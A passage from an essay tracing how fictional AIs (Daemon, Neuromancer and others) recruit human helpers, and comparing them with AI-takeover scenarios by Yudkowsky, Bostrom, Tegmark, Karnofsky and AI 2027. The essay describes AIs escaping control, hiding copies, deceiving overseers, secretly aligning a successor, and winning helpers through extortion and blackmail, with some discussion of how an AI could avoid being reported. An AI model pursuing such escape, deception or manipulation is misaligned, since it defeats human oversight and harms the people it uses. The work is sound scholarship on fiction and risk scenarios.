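Gibson also avoided the criticism that Byrd made of Ryan. Readers can ask how P-1 learns English from nothing, but Wintermute was built by a rich family's engineers and can already talk. Gibson never explains how they managed it, and he knew too little about computers to say much. In an introduction to the novel on the site of its publisher, Random House, he suspects that the book owes much of its long life to his "almost perfect ignorance of the technology". He thinks the parts he made up are still vivid, while the few things he knew about, such as the rattling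 keys of a mechanical printer, now look odd. Case's urgent request for a modem also looks dated, as does the three megabytes of stolen memory that thieves kill Linda Lee for.

The recruiting plot needs little more than a machine that can hold a conversation, read people's records and spend its owner's money without the owner noticing. Gibson rewrote the first two-thirds of the book a dozen times, partly to make the plot "vaguely plausible", and he put most of his care into what each crew member wants and who might catch them.

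## Daemon and other fiction from 1991 to 2009

The internet opened to ordinary business in the first half of the 1990s, so novelists no longer had to invent a network that reached banks, employers and telephones. Fictional machines could look for money and people on the same network that readers used for work and shopping. Daniel Suarez made the fullest use of this in *Daemon* (2006), whose machine has no mind. Three other novels and a film from the same two decades featured or hinted at a thinking machine.

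An AI narrates Thomas T. Thomas's *ME: A Novel of Self-Discovery* (1991). Pinocchio Inc., a San Francisco company, builds ME, short for Multiple Entity, to steal data from other organisations' computers without the owners noticing. ME therefore runs wherever its makers send it, and the company pays its bills. Its first helpers are the staff who built it, and they presumably keep helping as long as the stolen data is valuable. Algis Budrys, who had suspected Heinlein's Mike of manipulating its friends, reviewed the book in 1992. He disliked its view of human nature but praised its account of how a program might gain autonomy and manipulate people.

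In Ken MacLeod's *The Star Fraction* (1995), Britain has broken up into small states and enclaves, and the Army of the New Republic is fighting to restore a fallen government. The army's Black Plan is a program that runs hidden in other people's systems and manages the rebels' economy through ordinary electronic trade. One of the people it uses is Jordan Brown, a secret atheist who works on the markets from a fundamentalist Christian enclave in London. A figure called the Black Planner contacts him on the network and offers to pay him to put through a transaction. Jordan agrees because he needs money to leave home.

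Vinge returned to the subject in *Rainbows End* (2006). European, Japanese and Indian intelligence officers hire Rabbit, who appears as a cartoon rabbit, to investigate a biology laboratory in San Diego. Vinge strongly hints that Rabbit is an AI but never confirms it, and nobody knows where it runs. Its clients supply the money, and Rabbit finds helpers through "affiliances", online subcontracts in which each person does one small piece of work and may never learn who is at the top. It promises each important recruit something personal. Robert Gu, a poet cured of Alzheimer's disease, wants his lost talent back, and Rabbit says it can arrange that. Rabbit's dealings depend on digital certificates from a Swiss bank, so its clients can attack it by having the certificates revoked.

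In the film *Eagle Eye* (2008), a Pentagon intelligence computer called ARIIA uses threats to recruit people. It decides that the American government's leaders are a danger to the country and plans to kill them, acting through telephones, traffic lights and cranes. ARIIA puts $751,000 into the bank account of Jerry Shaw, who works in a copy shop, and has weapons delivered to his flat. Then a woman's voice telephones to tell him the FBI is about to arrive. ARIIA needs Jerry because his dead twin brother locked the system, and only Jerry can pass for him. It forces a second stranger, Rachel Holloman, to help by threatening to derail the train carrying her son. Because Jerry has been framed, he can't go to the police for protection, and his fear of arrest gives him another reason to obey the voice.

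### A program that waits for an obituary

Suarez was a software consultant to large companies when he wrote *Daemon*. He said in Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez* that he got the idea from noticing that an algorithm he was working on "tells a thousand people what to do". He thought someone who put small programs in the right places could do a great deal before anyone noticed. He began writing in 2002, and by early 2004 he had 1,135 pages, which he split into two books.

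Suarez recalled in *Carsten Kuhr Interviews Daniel Suarez* (2015) that literary agents found *Daemon* "too technical". He published it himself in December 2006 as Leinad Zeraus, his own name backwards. In Publishers Weekly's *The Power of the Web* (2008), he said he chose the pen name because it was easy to find on Google. He told Time that he also didn't want clients to know he was writing about hacking while he worked inside their networks. Dutton reissued the novel in January 2009, and it became a bestseller.

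The story starts when Matthew Sobol, a 34-year-old designer of online games, dies of brain cancer. He has left behind a daemon, which in computing is a program that runs in the background and acts at a set time or when a particular event occurs. This one monitors the news for reports of his death. Once they appear, it kills Joseph Pavlos and Chopra Singh, two programmers who unwittingly helped build it.

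In a passage of the novel quoted by the book blogger Warwick, a character explains that the Daemon is narrow AI and not "a thinking, talking, sentient machine". It consists of rules that look for recognisable patterns or events.

Suarez described how the Daemon works in a 2011 interview with Frank Rieger for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Daemon*. It is built around a "logic tree", a branching set of instructions in which each outcome leads to a particular next step. Its three initial goals are to infect corporate networks, find human followers through consumer data and social networks, and manage what those followers do. The Daemon sets a task, attaches a reward or a threat to it, and scans public newsfeeds until it finds signs that somebody has completed the task. It then moves on to the next step.

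This takes little intelligence, because the program can match words without understanding them. Suppose, to invent an example, that the Daemon is programmed to have a warehouse destroyed. One rule offers $20,000 for the job. Another searches the local papers for the words "fire" and "warehouse" near the street's name. When two papers carry all three, it releases the payment and starts the next task.

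Suarez avoids the difficulty that Byrd found in *The Adolescence of P-1*, where a program somehow teaches itself English. The Daemon only has to match patterns, and when the plot needs persuasive speech, it usually comes from recordings Sobol made before he died, which his recruits and victims see and hear. Sobol hardly counts as a go-between, since he doesn't hide the program behind him, but he gives people a human being to fear or admire.

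The program runs in pieces across many computers without their owners' knowledge. Natalie Philips, a cryptographer at the National Security Agency, guesses that there may be thousands of copies of each component and that the program can rebuild itself after losing some of them. Sobol's mansion, with a large collection of computers in the basement, looks like its headquarters. When the FBI and police go in, automated defences kill many of them, and a bomb then levels the house. The Daemon keeps running because the mansion was partly a decoy. P-1 had ended up in one fortified building that an army could surround. Suarez puts the same kind of siege near the beginning of his story and uses it as a diversion.

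### Inheritance and protection money

The Daemon inherits its first money from Sobol. In a passage that Kevin Carson quotes in a 2010 review, also on the P2P Foundation page, Philips reports that tens of millions of dollars left Sobol's accounts for offshore banks immediately after his death. He had also taken out large loans in his last months, and that money went abroad on the same day. This is simpler than anything in the earlier books, because Sobol owned the accounts and could give the instructions while he was alive, so nobody has to break into a bank. The transfers attract attention only after the money has gone.

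Even so, tens of millions would not last long. Paying five thousand operatives $50,000 each would cost $250 million a year, excluding equipment such as cars and machine tools. The Daemon therefore needs an income, which it gets by taking over companies.

Sobol's program first spreads worms through a company's network and recruits employees who resent their employer. Carson found the recruitment easy to believe at a time of lay-offs and benefit cuts. Sobol then appears in a video for the company's senior managers. He tells them that his program controls their computer systems and will erase the company's data if they contact the authorities. Otherwise, business will continue as before, perhaps more smoothly. He says they will eventually be glad they cooperated, especially as they take customers from competitors that refused.

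Many companies refuse to pay the Daemon and lose both their data and their backups, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Cybersecurity Canon* (2014). The others pay a small percentage of their revenue. A thousand companies with average sales of $100 million would pay $1 billion a year at a rate of one per cent. The Daemon also charges the criminal gangs that it allows to survive.

The scheme is well designed as extortion. Each set of managers has to decide alone, without knowing which other companies have given in, and agreeing does a company far less harm than refusing. The ruined competitors make the threat credible. The destruction of the backups is the hardest part to believe, because a worm cannot erase a tape in a locked cabinet. Presumably the resentful employees do jobs like this.

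Sobol compares the arrangement to *Sacculina*, a parasite that grows through a crab's body and takes control of its behaviour. In a passage quoted in *From Parasite to Symbiont* (2025), he says that successful parasites don't kill us but make us do the work of keeping them alive. The comparison fits the companies, since they keep the computers running, pay the electricity bill and have strong reasons to hide the infection. It fits the people who work for the Daemon directly less well, because most of them know about it and want something from it.

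### Gragg, Mosely, Anderson and Sebeck

The Daemon recruits mostly through hidden parts of Sobol's games, which pick out players with the right skills and personality. The games have so many players that the Daemon can wait for suitable people to find it. Vinge's Mailman waited in much the same way, using a teleprinter, but its potential recruits all came from one small club.

Brian Gragg is the Daemon's first operative. He is an identity thief who made enemies of some hackers in the Philippines and let them kill his partner in his place. He finds and beats a secret level in one of Sobol's games. The level is part of a test that continues in the real world, where he has to break into the computers of a remote building. When he succeeds, Sobol's recorded voice tells him that society threw him away and that he is intelligent, self-reliant and resourceful, "traits I need in my soldiers". Gragg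 takes the name Loki and receives driverless cars to fight with and a shirt that lets him sense what is happening all around him.

Wintermute studied each candidate's life before it chose a crew, whereas Sobol wrote a test and took whoever passed it. A test suits a program that understands nothing, because a computer can easily check whether a player has finished a level or opened a locked system. It also explains how a recording could seem to know Gragg so well. Almost anybody who solved those puzzles would be clever and resourceful, and a man who spends his nights searching a game for secret rooms may well feel that society has little use for him.

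Charles Mosely, a former drug dealer and convicted killer, works as a telemarketer inside a privately run prison in Texas. The Daemon has him transferred to a minimum-security prison and then released. Ordinary staff let him out because they trust the false information on their computers, much like the flight controller whom P-1 deceives. Mosely travels under a new identity to an office that the Daemon controls, where it questions and accepts him. He becomes a security operative whose jobs include executions.

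The interview is harder for a rule-based program than the game, since a man can answer a question in any words he likes, and he can lie. A brain scan could help by turning his reaction into a measurement that a rule can compare with a threshold. In practice, scanners are much less reliable lie detectors than this requires. N. Katherine Hayles, a scholar of literature and technology, published an article on Suarez's two novels in 2015, "Brain Imaging and the Epistemology of Vision".

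Mosely asks only that the Daemon find his missing son, Ray, and protect him. It does, and its operatives bring the boy up in a safe home. The favour is a reward, but it also gives Mosely a reason not to leave. Because the people looking after his son work for the Daemon, it is an unspoken threat.

Anji Anderson is a television reporter whose employer has just fired her, after years of giving her light stories because of her looks. A firm called Daedalus Research, Inc. pays her a generous retainer, and in return she pursues stories that suit the Daemon. She feels secure for the first time in her life and thinks of herself as "a kept woman". The firm is a front company, but it doesn't deceive her, because she assumes the Daemon owns it.

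A reporter is an especially valuable recruit for a program that learns about the world from the news. Anderson can make the public believe something, and the wording of her reports can also trigger one of the Daemon's rules. Anyone who understood the rules could do the same, so the Daemon has a reason to keep her happy.

With Anderson's help, the Daemon uses evidence against Pete Sebeck, the detective who first investigated the deaths of Pavlos and Singh. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2010) summarises the false story that Sebeck and his mistress tricked the dying Sobol, whose mind was failing, and invented the Daemon to profit when shares in Sobol's company collapsed. The story is easier to believe because Sebeck really was having an affair. A court sentences him to death. Some officials realise he is innocent, but the government goes ahead with the execution so that it can keep telling the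 public the Daemon was a hoax.

Sebeck receives the lethal injection but later wakes up, because the Daemon has faked his death. It orders him to prove that humanity deserves to be free of it. He is the only one of the four recruits who never applied, took money or asked a favour. He has lost his job and his reputation, he is legally dead, and the state may try to kill him again if he reappears. Because the Daemon framed him, he now depends on it, as Jerry depends on the machine that frames him in *Eagle Eye*.

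### Levels, credits and penalties

The Daemon's recruits meet on the Darknet, a private network with its own virtual world. Members wear glasses that lay this world over the real one. They see one another's names, ranks and reputations floating above their heads, along with tasks and objects that are invisible to everyone else. Ranks run from 1 to 200, like levels in a game, and higher ranks bring more power.

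The network divides work into pieces small enough to hide their purpose. In one scene a machine shop receives a three-dimensional plan over the network and prepares to cut the parts. Other members fit parts to cars and motorcycles, test the results or deliver them. The vehicles are driverless cars that can run people down and riderless motorcycles armed with swords. Hibbert (2012), in *Daemon & Freedom*, found it unsettling how willingly recruits take on unexplained tasks, even when they are obviously handling weapons. Like WOTAN in *Doctor Who*, the Daemon uses people to build machines that can act physically without them.

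Members who finish a job immediately get confirmation and a reward. *From Parasite to Symbiont* cites a killing that earns the operative 2,000 network credits. Members also rate one another, so a bad reputation follows a person everywhere. Serious offences bring harsher penalties. The article describes a member who loses access to every service for hoarding communal goods, and Suarez told Rieger that the system "will kill you if you try to wreck" it.

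The Fourmilab reviewer thought the reward scheme was the cleverest thing in the book. Intelligent people already spend enormous amounts of time and money earning imaginary credits in online games. The reviewer argued that a game offering them real wealth, independence and power over others would have no shortage of volunteers. The review quotes Philips on how the Daemon differs from an ordinary worm: "It doesn't hack systems. It hacks society."

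Rank also ties members to the Daemon more closely than wages would. An employee can leave for a competitor that pays more and keep his savings, but a Darknet member's level and reputation are worth nothing elsewhere and disappear if the network does. The higher members rise, the more they have to lose, so the Daemon can count on its most capable people to defend it. Suarez made this point to Rieger when he called the followers "people invested in the survival of the system".

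### Whether fixed rules could foresee so much

Rieger told Suarez that Sobol "must have possessed supernatural powers" to write and test so much software and predict events. Palo Alto Networks liked the book but also found it hard to believe that Sobol could anticipate every major response for three years and prepare a flawless plan for each. Fourmilab observed that companies test online games at length before release, whereas most of the Daemon's parts run for the first time after Sobol's death. Hibbert considered it "completely unbelievable" that one man could have built the Daemon with at most two colleagues.

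In Suarez's novel *Daemon*, Sobol did not write the Daemon alone. He ran a successful games company and gave pieces of the work to many developers who didn't know what it was for. In a talk at Microsoft, also titled *Daemon*, Suarez said that all the technology the book depicted was accurate and in current use. In another talk titled *Daemon*, at the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco in August 2008, Suarez (2008) warned about bots, simple programs that already decided who got a loan or recorded which cars had passed a toll. According to the foundation's summary, he compared them to parasites, which can do great harm without any intelligence. Stray, in *Weak AI Will Win*, concluded from the same talk that people could lose control long before anything on the internet became conscious.

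Bots can affect people's lives without understanding them, but that argument doesn't apply to Sobol's program. A program that scores loan applications does the same thing thousands of times a day while its owners watch and correct it. Sobol's program has to deal with police, spies and executives who are trying to beat it, and he can't correct it.

Sobol could not have planned for every possible sequence of events. If his opponents had three choices at each of ten stages, there would be 59,049 possible histories, each needing its own instructions. But a rule such as "if a company contacts the police, erase its data" works regardless of what happened before, so a few hundred rules of this sort could cover a great many situations.

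The Daemon's rules can still fail, and the chance of a failure grows with each step in a plan. A plan with 40 steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, has a 13 per cent chance of working. If the Daemon gives every step to two people who act independently, each step has a 99.75 per cent chance of success and the whole plan has a 90 per cent chance. This supports Suarez's claim that Sobol could make up for errors by avoiding single points of failure. Suarez told Rieger that a mistake might be fatal to one line of action, or to one follower, without affecting the rest.

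Backup agents help only if their failures are unrelated. If the Daemon's rule is wrong, a backup who follows it correctly will repeat the error. Some operations also allow only one attempt. The Daemon can test thousands of gamers and lose most of them, but it has one chance to get Sebeck out of an execution chamber alive. The novel is most plausible when the Daemon recruits or extorts people in bulk, and least plausible in the elaborate single operations that make it exciting.

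The Daemon's reliance on the news also makes it vulnerable to false reports. A mistaken obituary for Sobol would have started his revolution while he was still alive. The news agency Bloomberg made such a mistake in August 2008, when it accidentally published an obituary for Steve Jobs. Sobol could have programmed the Daemon to wait for several independent reports, but newspapers copy one another, and a government that knew about the Daemon could plant the same false story in all of them.

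Suarez's best defence is that the rules had to run the network only until enough capable people had joined, so Sobol didn't have to foresee events beyond that point. Sobol provided the first tasks, but as members gained power they began to set their own tasks and extend the logic tree. Suarez said that by the time the network had millions of members, it was no longer what Sobol had designed. Members judged success by voting, and they supplied the understanding that the program lacked.

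This only partly solves the problem. The FBI raids the mansion and the Daemon frames Sebeck in the early months, when there are few members to correct mistakes. Suarez admitted to Rieger that he had written scenes in which the Daemon made errors or left a follower stuck in a hopeless loop. He thought them accurate but cut them because they slowed the story. These cuts at least partly explain the flawless performance that bothered his critics.

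### Why people obey

In *A New Hegemonic Hope*, Giguère (2013) attributed the Daemon's power to its ability to motivate large numbers of people whom the economy had treated badly. He asked whether it motivates them by guiding them along a path, by seducing them into giving up their own judgment, or by following a plan so rational that it naturally carries them forward. He thought the novels made it difficult to settle on any of these.

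Hibbert gave a plainer explanation, that some recruits assume on little evidence that the network shares their values, while others badly need work or somewhere to belong and ignore their doubts about what they are building. He disagreed with Suarez's politics and disliked the violence, but he found it plausible that many people would go along with an AI that had got this far.

Gragg, Mosely and Anderson fit Hibbert's account quite well. Each has lost a place in ordinary society, or never had one, and the Daemon offers a new one along with pay. None of them joins to reform the world, and any shared belief comes later. Deception is less important than in most of the earlier books, because the operatives generally know they are working for the Daemon, though they don't always know the purpose of their tasks.

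In the sequel, *Freedom™* (January 2010), Loki tells Philips that members don't obey the Daemon "like automatons" and that the Darknet only reflects the people in it. Giguère took this as evidence that the Daemon is more than a predetermined plan. But Loki is not neutral, since he holds one of the highest ranks and enjoys using it. *From Parasite to Symbiont* is more sceptical about members' freedom. It says that entry depends on performing well and following the system's procedures, that members have no right of appeal, and that losing access can mean losing the means to live.

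*Freedom™* broadens the Daemon's following and portrays its recruits more sympathetically. The first few thousand were mostly misfits and sociopaths, but millions of ordinary people now join, including farmers and families in Midwestern towns, who use the Darknet to produce their own food, power and tools. Suarez told *Time* that he wanted readers to see a horrible villain at first and then wonder whether there were worse ones. Mosely, the former executioner, helps to rescue Sebeck from the Daemon's enemies. Sebeck, the conscript, travels through the new communities and decides that the Daemon is not a threat.

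In the sequel, Loki's own punishment supports his claim about the Darknet. Sobol had chosen him as a soldier, and he leads an attack on the enemy's headquarters, killing civilians as well as troops. Members all over the network lower his rating in disapproval. When he refuses to stop, a virtual champion that the community has created cuts his rank from the fifties to ten, and he loses his weapons.

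## Takeover scenarios from 2008 to 2026 and what they owe to the novels

While Suarez was preparing his thriller *Daemon* for publication in 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky was drafting a chapter on AI for an academic book about global catastrophes. Yudkowsky was a self-taught theorist who had helped found a small AI safety institute. Both men imagined a program that gets strangers on the internet to do physical work for it, and Yudkowsky used the idea to argue that the danger was real.

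Later takeover scenarios are longer and look more like the novels, with hidden copies, false identities and hired help. Some of this may be borrowed. But anyone who thinks for long about how a program could act in the physical world will probably consider having it pay somebody, so the idea could well have arisen independently.

### From one helper to a whole economy

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* describes an AI far more intelligent than people that needs a small physical job done before it can build machinery of its own. It looks for at least one person online who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story" into doing it. Yudkowsky doesn't explain where the money comes from or how the AI picks its helper. He allows about a week for the whole process, after which the AI has no use for blackmail or "marching robot armies".

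This recruiting plot is much smaller than any in the novels. The AI needs its helper only once, for an afternoon's work, so it doesn't matter if he becomes suspicious the following week.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave a fuller account in *Superintelligence* (2014). His AI starts on its developers' computers and hides its intentions while it prepares. It may talk a guard into giving it internet access, or hack its way out. It can then earn money through online business, legal or otherwise, and hire or persuade people to do physical work for it. Bostrom also reprinted Yudkowsky's scenario, with credit. He offered such plans as illustrations, since a machine cleverer than people might well think of a better one.

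Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, opened *Life 3.0* (2017) with a short story. The Omega Team, a secret group inside a large company, builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it cut off from the internet. Prometheus first earns about a million dollars a day on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, by doing tasks that customers think people are doing. It then makes animated films, and later inventions that the team sells through front companies. The engineers at these companies don't know who designed the products. The team eventually uses the money to buy news channels and political power.

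In this version the Omegas control Prometheus and use it to take over the world. A later chapter describes how Prometheus might escape from them. Prometheus studies a team member named Steve, whose wife has recently died, and appears to him on a screen as his wife. Steve brings in her old laptop, hoping to recover more of her, and Prometheus uses it to get out.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky dropped the assumption that the AI must be a genius. He imagined that a company had trained a system about as capable as a remote worker. In his example, training took 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy took 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for one year, equal to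 about six per cent of the world's working-age population.

These copies could earn money by trading or research, but people could still shut down the buildings they run in. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs would address this by recruiting human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The AIs would give the allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters". Because it would officially belong to people, the authorities would find the danger hard to detect.

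Karnofsky also considered a world that had deliberately built very few AIs. A single AI might break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people and start earning money. To outsiders, the operation could look like a group of traders renting computers. The scenario is very close to the plot of *The Adolescence of P-1*, with a trading account in place of the false bank entries.

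Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI at a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable copies itself out of the company's control, obtains money online and works through people, many of whom don't know they are serving an AI.

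The two authors disagree with Karnofsky about promises. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to honour a deal it made when it was weaker. Even training an AI to keep deals might only give it an odd preference that resembles promise-keeping in the way that ice cream resembles the food that helped our ancestors to have children. Karnofsky doesn't assume that AIs are so different from us, so his can make the offer sincerely. Recruitment depends only on whether the helper believes the promise, though what happens to the helper afterwards depends on whether it was true.

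*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, hardly needs a recruiting plot. Its AIs already work inside OpenBrain, a fictional American company with enormous data centres and the government's attention. Agent-4 does the research for its successor, Agent-5, and secretly tries to make it loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. In the ending where the AIs take over, officials and executives give Agent-5 factories and robots because they trust its advice and are competing with China.

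Kokotajlo discussed the physical side of this in a later podcast interview with Rodriguez. He compared it to wartime, when governments converted ordinary factories to make weapons. Car plants could make robots, and AIs in a data centre could direct the robots' movements. Before there were enough robots, AIs might coach unskilled people through the work. These people would be operatives in the sense used here, but they would have ordinary jobs supervised by AIs, and nobody would have to trick them.

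### The four questions, answered twice

| Work | Where the AI runs | First money | First helper | What keeps the helper working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Adolescence of P-1* | Thousands of other people's mainframes | The banks' own computers | Its maker, whose name is in its code | Loyalty, helped by a grant |
| *True Names* | Hidden in government systems | Unexplained | A hacker who answers its letters | The promise of a country |
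| *Neuromancer* | Its owners' computer in Berne | Apparently its owners' companies | A mental patient, through his therapy computer | A new personality |
| *Daemon* | In pieces on many computers | Its dead maker's fortune | A gamer who passes a test | Pay, rank and belonging |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Unstated | Unstated | Anybody suitable online | Pay, blackmail or a false story |
| *Superintelligence* | Its developers' computers, then the internet | Online business | Perhaps a guard | Persuasion or pay |
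| *Life 3.0* | Its makers' sealed system | Small online jobs | Its makers, or Steve in the escape | Profit, or grief and deception |
| Cold Takes | Company servers, then allies' property | Trading and research | Unstated | Deception, threats or promises |
| *If Anyone Builds It* | Its developer's computers, then elsewhere | Obtained online | Strangers online | Often deception |
| *AI 2027* | Its developer's data centres | The developer's budget | The developer's staff | Its usefulness and fear of China |

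The scenarios are vaguest about the first helper, the part the novelists worked hardest on. Apart from Steve, hardly any of the helpers has a personal history or a reason to be lonely. A forecaster can omit these details by assuming that someone among several billion people will agree to help, while Gibson needed a particular man whom Wintermute could reach without alarming his nurses.

That argument is reasonable, but it leaves out the risk of being reported. If an AI approaches a million people and one in 100,000 agrees, it has ten helpers. But if one in 10,000 reports the approach to the police, there are also 100 reports. Most might lead to nothing, as most reports of fraudulent emails do. A cautious AI could also approach fewer people and study them first, as Wintermute does. The novelists still paid more attention to this risk. In *Neuromancer* the Turing police follow one recruit after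 another to the crew's hotel, and in *True Names* Wiley's real name exposes the Mailman's letters.

*AI 2027* answers the four questions easily because the AI industry had changed. In 2008 an author could still imagine a breakthrough in a small laboratory, where a machine would have to find money before it could do much. By 2025 companies were spending billions of dollars on AI and connecting it to the internet for customers. An AI in such a company has the advantages Heinlein gave Mike, including owners who depend on it.

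### Four tests for borrowing

The clearest evidence of borrowing is a written acknowledgement. Without one, a reader can look for shared details that a takeover scenario doesn't need. Mapmakers relied on such details when they invented streets to catch rivals who copied their maps. It also helps to know whether the later author had read the earlier book. Even then, a match proves little if someone starting from the same problem would have reached the same idea anyway. American copyright law similarly doesn't protect scenes that follow naturally from a situation.

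Yudkowsky has left the clearest record of a debt to this fiction. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled taking Vinge's "True Names" out of the library and finding, on page 47, a sentence predicting that human history would reach "a kind of singularity", a point past which existing ways of predicting the future stop working. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work. Within months he published an essay on the subject.

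Yudkowsky's acknowledgement concerns superhuman intelligence and its unpredictable effects. He doesn't mention the Mailman, its teleprinter or the hackers it recruits, though he had the chance to read about them. His message opens with a line from the foreword to *True Names and Other Dangers*, so he probably borrowed that collection, which includes the novella.

By 1996, Yudkowsky was already thinking about how a machine might use people. That year he took part in a mailing-list argument about whether a superhuman mind could talk its way out of confinement (Yudkowsky 1996). One participant thought a robot that gave valid reasons for its release would deserve to be released. Yudkowsky replied that people, including himself, are "easily fooled". His side's argument was that if any words could persuade a guard, a vastly superior mind would find them. This follows from assuming a vast difference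 in intelligence, so the idea need not have come from a novel.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) recommends fiction including Vinge's later novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, two books by Greg Egan, and James Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, which Byrd compared with Ryan's book. It also recommends Astro Teller's *Exegesis*, which tells the story of an escaped program through its emails. The list omits *The Adolescence of P-1* and *Neuromancer*, but Yudkowsky chose books for their bearing on friendly AI, so he might have left out a story about recruiting even if he knew it well. He also left out "True Names", although he had certainly read at least part of that book.

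Web searches for Yudkowsky's name with *The Adolescence of P-1* and with *Neuromancer* turn up no mention of either novel by him. This is only weak evidence that neither book influenced him, because he has written an enormous amount, much of it on old mailing lists and forums that search engines cover poorly.

*Daemon* is easier to rule out as a source for Yudkowsky's chapter. Yudkowsky dated his draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* 31 August 2006, and Suarez published the novel that December. Suarez had more than 1,000 pages by early 2004, so he can't have taken the idea from the chapter either. The two writers had different purposes but came to the same device at nearly the same time. They could both have taken it from older fiction, but the coincidence also suggests that the internet had made the idea fairly obvious.

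The other authors mainly acknowledged one another. Bostrom edited the book that contained Yudkowsky's chapter and later reprinted the passage. Karnofsky cited Bostrom's chapter on an AI's "cognitive superpowers", used Ajeya Cotra's estimates of computing costs, and thanked the researcher Carl Shulman. He mentioned the *Terminator* films only as a joke about what he had in mind. Bostrom, Tegmark and Karnofsky may all have read *Neuromancer*, which has sold millions of copies, but having read it would not show that any of them took a plot from it.

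The best candidate for an unnecessary shared detail is Steve's dead wife, whose face Tegmark's Prometheus uses to persuade him. Wintermute similarly tries to speak to Case through Linda Lee, his murdered girlfriend, and Neuromancer later tempts him to stay with her on a beach. The resemblance is striking because a program could persuade a man without imitating a dead woman.

There are still good reasons to doubt that Tegmark borrowed directly from Gibson. A machine looking for a person's strongest attachment would often find a dead partner, and other writers had used the device. In Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* (1961), an alien ocean sends a scientist a copy of his dead wife. The outcomes also differ, since the approach fails twice with Case and works with Steve. Tegmark could have taken the idea from Gibson, Lem, some later film, or thinking about grief.

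No scenario includes the novels' other memorable details, such as a message on a typewriter asking for the programmer by name, a grant for cold computer memory, or a program that waits for an obituary. Their absence is weaker evidence against borrowing than it looks, because a careful forecaster removes colourful details, each of which makes the forecast less likely to come true. Someone who borrowed the plot of *The Adolescence of P-1* and made it general would end up with something like Karnofsky's lone AI renting servers.

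Most of the remaining resemblances to the novels arose independently. Most ways to get a stranger's help involve pay, threats, deception or shared belief. Yudkowsky's three methods are the first three of these, and Karnofsky's list is only a little longer. Intelligence officers use a similar list, MICE (money, ideology, coercion and ego), to explain why people become spies. They also use deception in false-flag recruitment, where a spy thinks he is working for another country. They too had to get strangers to do risky things at a distance, and they arrived at these methods without computers.

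A writer could think of front companies almost as easily without the novels. Criminals and spies used them long before Heinlein had Mike set up LuNoHo. Renting a computer usually requires no visit, as Karnofsky pointed out, but a building must have a legal owner. An author who wants the AI to have a safe place to run therefore needs a person or a company to own the building.

The case for borrowing is thus strong for Yudkowsky's interest in superhuman minds but weak for the recruiting plot. Nothing shows that any scenario author took that plot from Ryan, Gibson or Suarez. Some may have done so without remembering it, but the tests would probably miss that.

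### What the scenarios left out

Hardly any scenario repeats P-1's search for its creator. The AIs in *Life 3.0* and *AI 2027* never lose touch with their makers, who watch them every day. The makers now serve as guards, whom the AI tries to persuade, or as employers, whom it tries to deceive. In *Life 3.0*, Prometheus chooses Steve because he is grieving, not because he is one of its creators.

The childlike mind of P-1 and HARLIE is also absent from the later scenarios. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that complicated human traits evolved and would no more appear by themselves in a program than a pizza would grow on a palm tree. In his 2008 chapter, he wrote that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. On this view, there is no more reason to expect P-1 to have a childhood than to expect it to know English.

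Tegmark even reversed the roles and made people the children. To explain why Prometheus might want to escape, he asked readers to imagine that a disease had killed everyone else over the age of five, and that a group of small children had locked them up and wanted their help. The comparison makes escape seem natural by giving the machine an adult human's impatience, which is the sort of assumption Yudkowsky warned against.

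The later scenarios also drop the heist. Wintermute's plan depends on Molly's leg holding up, Riviera staying loyal and one woman agreeing to say a password. These risks give Gibson a wonderful last act, but a forecaster would expect an intelligent planner to avoid them. Bostrom's AI tries never to make an attempt that people might detect and stop. Karnofsky's has so many copies and allies that no single one matters. In *AI 2027*, there are no Turing police to break in on OpenBrain, and Agent-4 researches a successor as part of its job.

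The scenarios kept the novels' order of events, in which the AI hides, gets money, finds people and then acquires a safe place to run. They also kept the idea that most helpers see only a small part of the plan, as in the machine shops in *Daemon*.

The fate of the human helpers has changed a great deal since the novels, where they matter to the end and some become friends of the machine. Mannie types in Mike's last trajectories, Gregory dies in front of P-1's computer, and the merged AI in *Neuromancer* pays its crew. In most of the scenarios, the AI uses people only until it has robots or better technology. The closest precedent in the earlier fiction is WOTAN, which has hypnotised Londoners build its War Machines. Using people temporarily also follows from the problem itself, and no scenario author is known to have taken the idea from *Doctor Who*.

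### The argument over fictional evidence

Critics have often dismissed takeover arguments as recycled science fiction. Jo Lindsay Walton makes a careful version of this charge in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, writing that the technology industry "has been devouring plenty of science fiction" and using it to inform speculation and hype, including in AI safety. Walton thinks stories of uprisings, modelled on human revolts, make it harder to describe the harms AI already does, such as surveillance, worse working conditions, biased official decisions and damage to the climate. These harms often fall on people with little power.

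Some writers trace ideas about AI risk to fiction. Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a timeline of early ideas about AI risk that includes Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. The economist Noah Smith, in *Go read some Vernor Vinge* (Noahpinion), credits Vinge's essays with nearly all the concepts people still argue about, and *True Names* with many of the standard ideas about AI and virtual worlds.

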